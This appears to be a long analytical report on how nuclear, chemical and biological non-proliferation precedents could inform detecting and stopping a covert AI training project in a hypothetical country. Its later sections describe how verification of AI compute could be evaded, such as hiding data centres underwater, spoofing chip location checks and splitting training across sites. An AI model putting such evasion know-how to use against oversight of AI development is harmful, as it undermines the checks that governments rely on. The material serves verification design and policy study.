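The IAEA's Board closed the Syria case on 9 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). By then Syria had hidden the uranium for nearly two decades, even though the IAEA had suspected it for most of that time and a foreign air force had already destroyed the reactor.

### The Security Council and the veto

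The IAEA has few penalties of its own. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back or suspend a state's membership rights. Its main sanction is to report a state to the UN Security Council, which has much greater powers.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise military force if it decides that a situation threatens international peace. UN members must carry out these decisions, even if another treaty says otherwise. The Council could therefore order C to admit inspectors to its data centre even though C had never signed an agreement on AI.

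Such a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling a dispute to which it is a party, but it can veto Chapter VII measures against itself. This is a particular problem for AI, because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have a veto. Either could block an order to open its own data centres, and either could protect a friendly host state.

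On the day it closed the Syrian case, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran had not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. Iran's ambassador called the referral a political tool.

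Inspectors got into Iran's Bushehr power plant that month but not the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. The IAEA does not know what has happened to that uranium. Iran has some excuse for refusing inspections that Syria lacked, because it may reasonably fear that information about its sites will help the next attack.

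Even when the permanent members of the UN Security Council agree, an order from the Council may not be enough to stop a weapons programme. The Council imposed binding sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and tightened them several times over the next decade, but North Korea kept building weapons.

### Inspection imposed on Iraq

Iraq faced far more intrusive inspections because it had just lost a war. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII. It required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accepted the terms to get a formal ceasefire. A ban on its oil exports would stay in place until it complied.

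The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, take documents, question officials and bring their own aircraft. No state had previously accepted similar inspections in peacetime.

Iraq obstructed the UN inspectors sent to find and dismantle its weapons programmes. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi forces surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not return documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq gave way under pressure from the UN Security Council, and inspectors went on to dismantle the nuclear programme and destroy large stocks of chemical weapons. But Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, four years after inspections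 began. It disclosed much more only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August.

The consensus behind resolution 687 didn't last. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002, when Iraq faced invasion. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could satisfy the inspectors. The inspectors, who had earlier struggled to find weapons Iraq was hiding, therefore also struggled to confirm its claim to have destroyed them.

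### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any of the 193 member states may request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors.

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a large majority of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that this takes three quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, who must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Under the IAEA's procedure, by contrast, the Board has to gather support for acting against a state that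 refuses access.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host state which site they want to see |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host takes them to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours after that | They inspect the site, unless the host agrees to a longer visit |
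| Within 30 days of finishing | They submit their final report |

While the inspectors wait outside, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site. To protect secrets, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before they see them, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it concealed is unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and can refer grave cases to the UN, where the veto applies again.

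No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention in the treaty's early years but did not request an inspection. Britain did not request one in Russia after the 2018 nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury.

A country that suspects cheating has several reasons not to request an inspection. It must describe its concern and the evidence for it, which may expose an informant or a way of collecting intelligence. The accused country has nearly five days after the inspectors land to remove evidence, and a report that finds nothing would help its case. It might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's laboratories. The longer countries go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile a new request probably seems. The mechanism may still have deterred some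 cheating, but nobody can measure that.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in Syria in 2018. They instead launched air strikes a week after a chemical attack in Douma. The OPCW had inspected one of the targets, a research centre near Damascus, the year before and reported no sign of banned work. A challenge inspection would have tested the allies' suspicions about that site, and Syria would have been in breach of the convention if it had refused. But an inspection would not have punished anyone for the Douma attack, and punishment was one of the main purposes of the strikes.

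### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, agreed to serve as one of its official custodians, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

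In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American scientists who examined the question disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The United States never took the case to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation there.

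The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites, where their hosts denied that the programme existed and restricted what the visitors could see. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on mutual visits, but these ended within a few years without Russia opening its military laboratories.

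Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could make the same objection, because data centres, like vaccine plants, do legitimate work that their owners want to keep private.

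### What this means for inspecting data centres

The chips in a data centre are the best substitute for nuclear material as something for inspectors to track, because they are hard to make and can be counted. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 20,000 chips in C would fill 2,500 servers weighing about 325 tonnes. C would struggle to remove them while inspectors watched the gate.

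The model itself is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. C could send it abroad over an ordinary commercial link of 10 gigabits a second in under half an hour, well within the 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection. An inspection therefore could not rule out a surviving copy. A claim by C to have deleted the weights would be even harder to verify than Iraq's claim to have destroyed its weapons.

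Training an AI model leaves no equivalent of uranium particles that inspectors could find on a wall 17 years later. The main records are logs, which the operator can alter or delete. The machines use electricity and give off heat during training, but so do machines serving a chatbot or simulating the weather. At Dair Alzour, showing that the building was a reactor was enough to prove a breach, but finding 20,000 chips in C would not be enough because, as with American end-use checks, counting chips doesn't show what they are doing.

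*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and China might check each other for hidden AI projects. The two countries would agree to declare training runs above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body could request access if something looked wrong. Chips might also use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing the details of the training. But access that reassures one side may expose valuable secrets of the other. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

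An AI agreement could not simply copy the chemical weapons rules either. Those rules allow the host to log off its computers, which makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve agent but not when they have come to a data centre to inspect the computers themselves.

The timetable of a challenge inspection would suit AI better than that of the IAEA's procedure. A challenge inspection takes at most about eight and a half days from the notice to the end of the visit, if the inspectors land promptly. The IAEA took 51 days just to get from its formal request to a finding against North Korea, and an AI project could complete much of a training run in that time. But governments have never used challenge inspections, probably because requesting one amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors regularly visited every large data centre, they could more easily look at a suspicious one without accusing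 anybody.

The chemical convention also obliges each member to make the banned activities a crime on its territory and for its citizens abroad. Malaysia had no such law to use against Speedmatrix. If the project was private and C had joined an AI treaty with a similar clause, C's police would have legal grounds to enter the data centre, and D's evidence might be enough to send them in. A government that had known nothing of the project could also invite foreign inspectors, as Romania did. If C was running the project itself, D would probably be refused access, as the IAEA was in North Korea and Syria.

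## The Khan network and its many jurisdictions

Iran, Libya and North Korea got some of their nuclear technology from a private network run by A. Q. Khan, the engineer who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Some members' work was legal in the countries where they did it, and no single government could arrest them all.

### How the network divided its work

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that a bomb needs. Each machine concentrates it only slightly, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them.

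Khan worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used what he learned there in Pakistan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not been properly summoned. Dutch prosecutors gave up because they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank.

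By then, Khan had built up a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's programme. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how he later used it to sell the technology for profit. Libya, his largest customer, ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would have taken about a million parts.

| Country | What the network did there |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan supplied designs, used centrifuges and uranium gas |
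| United Arab Emirates | B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled money and forwarded goods from Dubai |
| Malaysia | A factory called SCOPE machined aluminium parts |
| Switzerland | The engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, supplied valves, machine tools and expertise |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, helped design and produce the piping |
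| South Africa | A workshop called Tradefin built the piping |
| Turkey | Two suppliers provided electrical equipment and aluminium castings |

Many of the people involved did not know what they were making. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff, who thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Urs Tinner, whom Tahir had placed there as a consultant, took back his drawings after each part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge.

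### The seizure of the BBC China's cargo

In 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would carry centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. They needed help to stop it. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that the German authorities and the shipping company became involved, and that an American warship escorted the ship to port. It docked at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks then took five containers to a guarded warehouse.

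The owner's cooperation avoided a legal problem, because a warship cannot legally board a foreign merchant ship at sea on the grounds that it carries centrifuge parts. In Taranto, the ship was under Italian jurisdiction, so the United States did not need the consent of Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates or Libya.

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure helped the American and British negotiators because it gave them proof they could show Libya without exposing all their informants. But it did not stop every delivery. Tahir told Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship got through, and that another supplier's electrical equipment reached Libya afterwards. According to Business Recorder, a further shipment of centrifuge parts arrived from Turkey in March 2004, and Libya reported it to inspectors.

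American officials credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush had launched in May 2003. Its members cooperate voluntarily to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods, but it gives them no new legal powers. John Wolf, the State Department's senior non-proliferation official at the time, said the operation was separate from the initiative and came from earlier efforts to track Khan (Boese, 2005, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*).

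The United States has separately negotiated agreements with Panama, Liberia and other flag states that speed up permission to search suspect ships. Similar agreements could help stop smuggled AI chips at sea, but they would be no use once the chips were in C's data centre.

### What the courts did

South African police searched Johan Meyer's company, Tradefin, on 1 September 2004 and found piping systems for a centrifuge plant. The Mail & Guardian (2006) reported that the charge sheet described equipment to serve 5,832 centrifuges. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence against two engineers, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges.

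The two men claimed that the equipment was for purifying water. Disproving this took an expensive investigation, with technical help from the IAEA. Wisser pleaded guilty in September 2007, received an 18-year suspended sentence and three years of supervision, and had to give up €2.8 million and 6 million rand. Geiges, who was terminally ill, received a 13-year suspended sentence in February 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Nuclear smuggler given suspended sentence* (2008).

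South Africa's representative at the IAEA, Abdul Minty, complained in a speech, *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007), that some unnamed countries "ideally placed to provide evidence" had given little or no help. German prosecutors made the same complaint about South Africa. A leaked American cable, US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), reports that they sent 15 requests for legal assistance in Lerch's case and that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia responded properly. One prosecutor said South Africa's refusal was particularly damaging because so much of the evidence was there.

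Swiss police had arrested Lerch in 2004. Switzerland extradited him to Germany the following year, after German prosecutors agreed to drop a treason charge. A court in Mannheim suspended his first trial in 2006, partly because foreign governments had not answered requests for evidence. Malaysia did send written testimony from Tahir but would not let him travel to Germany. The German court could not use the testimony because Lerch had a right to cross-examine Tahir, Time (2011) reported. Lerch pleaded guilty in October 2008. He received a sentence of five and a half years and paid €3.5 million, but served no more time in prison.

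The Swiss case against the Tinners took even longer, because they had also worked for the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government blocked a prosecution over that work and, under American pressure, secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence about their smuggling. But officials had missed some copies, and foreign governments and the IAEA had others, so prosecutors could rebuild their case. A plea bargain followed in September 2012 (Albright and Rietz, *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*). Urs was sentenced to 50 months and Marco to 41, which they had effectively already served, and their father received a two-year suspended sentence, according to UPI (2012).

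Other participants never faced trial. Malaysia cleared SCOPE's managers. It did not charge Tahir, but held him without trial for four years under a security law and released him in June 2008 (Taipei Times, 2008). A Turkish case was still unfinished in 2012, and Albright and Rietz thought prosecution was unlikely. The United Arab Emirates does not appear to have prosecuted anyone, although much of the trade went through Dubai.

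In 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on Khan, Tahir and others in the network. Dawn's *US imposes sanctions on AQ Khan, 12 others* lists several people whom no court had convicted. The United States could act against their business without winning a criminal case, as it had with the companies it blacklisted in Malaysia.

The intelligence services that helped break up the network also made its members harder to prosecute. Time reports that serious charges against Lerch were dropped partly because the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share information. Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, argue that the United States should have had the Tinners cooperate with Switzerland from the start. This might have produced a quicker trial, but informants have less reason to come forward if they expect to be tried. If D learned of an AI project from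 an engineer inside it, D would similarly have to choose between protecting the engineer and giving C's police evidence they could use in court.

### Why the same work was legal in one country and a crime in another

SCOPE and Tradefin both made equipment for Libya's enrichment plant, but different laws applied to them. South Africa required permits for nuclear equipment, including the piping systems found at Tradefin. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports, also listed these systems. Malaysia was not a member. Its nuclear licensing law did not cover SCOPE's parts, and it had not signed the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment.

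The case was awkward for the Malaysian police because the prime minister's son owned a stake in SCOPE's parent company. Time also found that Malaysia's export controls were so weak that much of Tahir's work was legal. Britain had much stronger controls but could not prosecute the businessman Peter Griffin, because its customs service had approved his sales. Griffin denied knowing that the sales were for enrichment.

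The law prosecutors could use also depended on what a defendant knew. Lerch could have faced up to 15 years under Germany's law on weapons of war. But the government could not prove that he had knowingly worked on Libya's nuclear weapons programme, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. The court convicted him under ordinary export law instead.

An AI project could divide its work in the same way. One company could rent the chips and another could prepare the data, without either knowing about the finished model. A law that punishes only those who knowingly help a dangerous project would miss many of these companies. A duty to obtain a licence or identify customers would be easier to enforce, because prosecutors would not have to prove what the company knew about the model.

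### Pakistan protects Khan

On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television to supplying nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and said the government had never authorised it. He had agreed to speak in return for assurances that he would not be prosecuted, according to PBS (2004). President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistani constitutional lawyer Aitzaz Ahsan objected that the president could pardon someone only after a conviction, as Dawn's *Controversy over 'pre-trial' pardon* (2004) reported. Khan remained under house arrest, which Pakistan gradually relaxed and then lifted in 2009.

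Pakistan would not let foreign investigators question Khan. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained about this in September 2004. When the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, asked for access in 2005, she was allowed only to submit written questions, according to The Daily Star's *Pakistan refuses US access to AQ Khan* (2005). Pakistan said it had investigated thoroughly and shared what it found. In 2010 its foreign ministry called Khan "a closed chapter", and he died in 2021.

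Khan withdrew his confession in 2008 and said the government had been fully aware of his activities. Albright and Rietz give this little credibility and think he was trying to restore his reputation. They believe he acted without authority in supplying Iran and Libya, and exceeded what the government had approved in North Korea. Foreign governments could not test either version by questioning him. They also had little power to make Pakistan allow this, since its nuclear programme had made Khan a national hero.

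### What resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* on 28 April 2004, largely in response to gaps that the Khan network had exposed and to fears of nuclear terrorism. The resolution binds every UN member because it was adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Some governments had objected that 15 states should not make law for the whole world.

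States must not support private groups or individuals who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid private parties from making, acquiring, transferring or using these weapons, or from helping or financing such activities. They must also secure weapons-related materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit and brokering. These controls extend to equipment and technology covered by existing treaties and supplier groups, even for states outside those groups.

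A committee of the UN Security Council's 15 members follows up by reviewing national reports and matching states that need help with those that offer it. It has no power to inspect a factory or prosecute a smuggler. France told the Council in 2004 that requiring unanimous decisions would ensure fairness, but the requirement also lets any member block a decision.

By August 2025, 185 states had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee. These reports describe countries' laws but are little evidence of how well customs officers apply them. The *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. The committee approved a guide to export controls only in 2025, and states don't have to follow it. The committee must complete its next full review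 by December 2027, according to Security Council Report (2026).

### Whether it would have stopped Khan

Resolution 1540 would have closed the legal gap in Malaysia if Malaysia had carried it out before SCOPE's first shipment in December 2002. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list includes specially designed centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, and the seized containers held 2,208 of each, so Malaysia would have had to control their export. But customs officers would still have had to recognise them, which even the country's nuclear experts found difficult.

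Malaysia took six years to pass a suitable law, the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*. It covers exports, transit, brokering and technical assistance, and can apply to conduct abroad. It also covers unlisted goods in some circumstances, which would have made it easier to charge Tahir.

Malaysia used the same law, which was prompted by nuclear smuggling, to require permits for AI chips in July 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that the trade ministry used a provision on unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. This gave Malaysia some control over chips leaving the country, but not over the remote use at issue in the Speedmatrix case.

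Resolution 1540 would probably have changed much less in Pakistan. Pakistan passed a new export control law in September 2004 and still kept investigators away from Khan. The resolution requires states to enforce their laws, but neither the committee nor a foreign court can overturn a pardon.

### A similar rule for AI

Resolution 1540 may already cover a few AI projects. If a company in C trained a model to help terrorists make a biological weapon, the resolution would require C to have a law against that assistance. People's Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned at a Security Council meeting in March 2026 that AI could contribute to the spread of such weapons. He also opposed the "abuse of export controls" in the name of non-proliferation, so China may resist a broader rule that resembles American chip controls.

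A broader rule would be harder to write. For nuclear equipment, the Security Council was able to use lists that exporting countries had agreed over decades. Few governments wanted private citizens to have nuclear weapons, but most want private companies to develop AI, so the rule would have to require licences for large training runs. It would probably also require data centres to identify their customers. Governments would have to agree on the threshold for a licence.

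If C did not know about the project, such a rule could help a lot. Its police would have a law to enforce when D sent them evidence. Unlicensed training would also be a crime in both countries, which would remove one obstacle to extraditing the engineers. C would need to pass the law in advance, because a training run takes far less time than the six years Malaysia took. C would also need to share evidence quickly, and the rule could require this more clearly than resolution 1540 does.

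If C were unwilling to act, it could pass the law and then license the project or investigate it slowly. D might hope to stop the project in a more cooperative country, as the United States did at Taranto. This worked against Khan because Libya still needed many shipments of parts. An AI project needs chips to cross borders at the start, but once they are installed, it can send its code and weights over the internet.

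The rule would fail if C was running the project. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI rule used the same definition, C could exempt even a private company by giving it a government contract.

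## What can be found out from outside the country

A law, a blacklist or a right of inspection helps D only once somebody suspects that the project in C exists. If C is running the project or doesn't want to look for it, D has to find it from outside. Researchers have proposed many ways to look for hidden AI development, but they designed most of them for treaties whose members accept outside checks, and only a few would work against a state that hasn't agreed to any.

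### Ten methods and the consent they need

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by the cooperation that each one needs.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | How a project might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, aerial and heat images | Nobody's | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Insiders who report | Nobody's | Keep the staff small and secretive |
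| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Mask the power use, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Use older or locally made chips |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | The host state's | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The state with the factory | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | The state where the developer works | Hide code, or use an organisation not registered as a developer |
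| Location tracking in chips | Chipmakers and their governments | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Chipmakers and their governments | Alter the chip's built-in software, or spread the training out |

The first five methods are harder to use alone than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that aircraft need access to C's airspace and that electricity records normally come from the utility. Wasil and colleagues avoid relying on the utility by including grid data obtained through espionage.

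Newer proposals mostly depend on access. Baker and colleagues propose combining security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford research group, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but one of its schemes involves installing special hardware there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide if inspectors on site could also question staff and examine machines. C can prevent all of this by keeping the inspectors and their equipment out.

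Finding a hidden project doesn't stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves enforcement outside its scope, and Wasil and colleagues leave it to future research.

### How much electricity the project would use

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, because its other processors, fans and network cards use power too. Cooling and electrical losses might add another fifth.

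2,500 servers × 10.2 kW × 1.2 ≈ 31 MW

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts. At that rate, the project's 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 20 megawatts.

Thirty megawatts would supply roughly 27,000 American homes. A grid company would certainly notice a customer using that much power, but such a customer wouldn't be unusual. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and a large aluminium smelter can use several hundred. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, so a steady load doesn't distinguish a data centre from a factory. It also wouldn't show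 that a data centre was training AI. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

C can ask its grid company who is using the power, as Malaysia plans to do with its data centres. D would have to steal the records or look for substations and power lines in satellite images. If the project had its own gas turbines, the grid company might have no record of it. Power use is also becoming a weaker clue as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

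### What satellites can and can't show

D can photograph C from orbit without C's permission. The most useful thing to look for is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off 10 megawatts of heat, which takes large cooling towers or chillers to remove. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, because a thousand chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

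They therefore think satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more. They acknowledge that the evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one computer program for recognising data centres in images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

The project in C is above the limit, but these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

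Teague and colleagues calculated that currents would usually disperse the heat of 100,000 H100s on the seabed at a depth of 35 metres, leaving a change at the surface smaller than natural variation. Infrared images would therefore usually miss such a data centre, although Wasil and colleagues had hoped they would reveal concealed ones because the heat is hard to mask. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the data centre's transformers, but it would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which would usually put it in C's territorial sea. Collecting evidence there could be illegal, as it was when Britain did so in Albania's territorial sea. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

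Even so, Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps half of those or fewer can lay the power cables a data centre needs, which is few enough for satellites to follow. The project would also need constant repairs. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, not all of them caused by chip faults. They think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much more practical, because lorries and workers attract no attention there.

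### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. But fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips, so governments can count the chips as they are made. B can also examine its own companies' sales and export records without asking C.

Those records still leave gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would leave around a million unaccounted for, which is 50 times as many as the project in C needs.

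An unusual surge in chip imports might also reveal the project, if the country's known data centres couldn't account for it. But C's officials may have falsified the customs data, and the chips may have come through several other countries. If the company bought its chips openly and lied only about their use, D could find the building from the records, but they wouldn't show what the chips were really being used for.

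### Location checks in chips

A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location and signing the reply with a secret digital key. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel there and back.

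300 km × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

If a chip replies quickly enough to a signal from Singapore, it must be within 600 kilometres. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. This is useful against smuggling, because a chip that should be in Singapore but is in Beijing can't reply in time. The test doesn't necessarily identify the host state, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 600 kilometres of Singapore.

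The main weakness is that engineers could extract the key and leave another machine in Singapore to reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a capable state, and thought more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips might take one or two years, plus about another year to produce and fit, but fitting it would require physical access, which C could refuse. C could also keep the chips off the internet, although their silence would be suspicious if the rules required a reply.

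Like an end-use check, a location check can't show what a chip is doing.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad and make sellers report diversions they learn of. Its supporters in Congress were still pressing for it in 2026, and it does not appear to have become law by early December.

China objects to such features on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China's worry is understandable even if Nvidia was right, because a chip that reports to a foreign server gives foreigners information about its owner, and a later version might let them switch it off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about checks that can also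 be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A host state that isn't satisfied may buy Chinese chips instead.

### Training across several sites

Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centres because the chips need to exchange so much data. Newer methods need less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes only at intervals.

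Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and using about 6 megawatts. They argue that if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. The smaller project in C could put 1,000 chips at each of 20 sites. Each site would use about 1.5 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites are likely to find it.

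The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement that tries to prevent this by limiting connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that this is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any home connection. At that speed, sending a two-terabyte model once takes about 11 minutes, so sites that exchanged updates every six hours would use the link only 3 per cent of the time. The limit would therefore hinder training methods that need constant communication much more than those that don't, although infrequent exchanges can make training less efficient.

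The sites could also be in different countries. If the 20 sites were spread evenly over five countries, each government would have police power over 4,000 chips, and closing its sites would leave the project with four fifths of its computing power. Each government might think the sites on its territory were too small to worry about. A law that sets a threshold for the total calculations in a run would still apply, but a government would need information from the other four to know that the run had passed it.

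D would then have to persuade five governments to act, preferably at the same time, because the first raid would warn the other sites. German prosecutors had trouble getting evidence about the Khan network from several countries, years after it had stopped operating. The sites would have to keep exchanging data, however. Encryption would hide the contents of these transfers but not their size, so a telecoms company or an intelligence agency might notice the pattern.

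### Insiders and intelligence agencies

An insider can tell D what the chips are doing, which neither a satellite nor an electricity bill can show. Governments could encourage insiders to come forward by offering them money and protection. Wasil and colleagues cite an American scheme that pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch.

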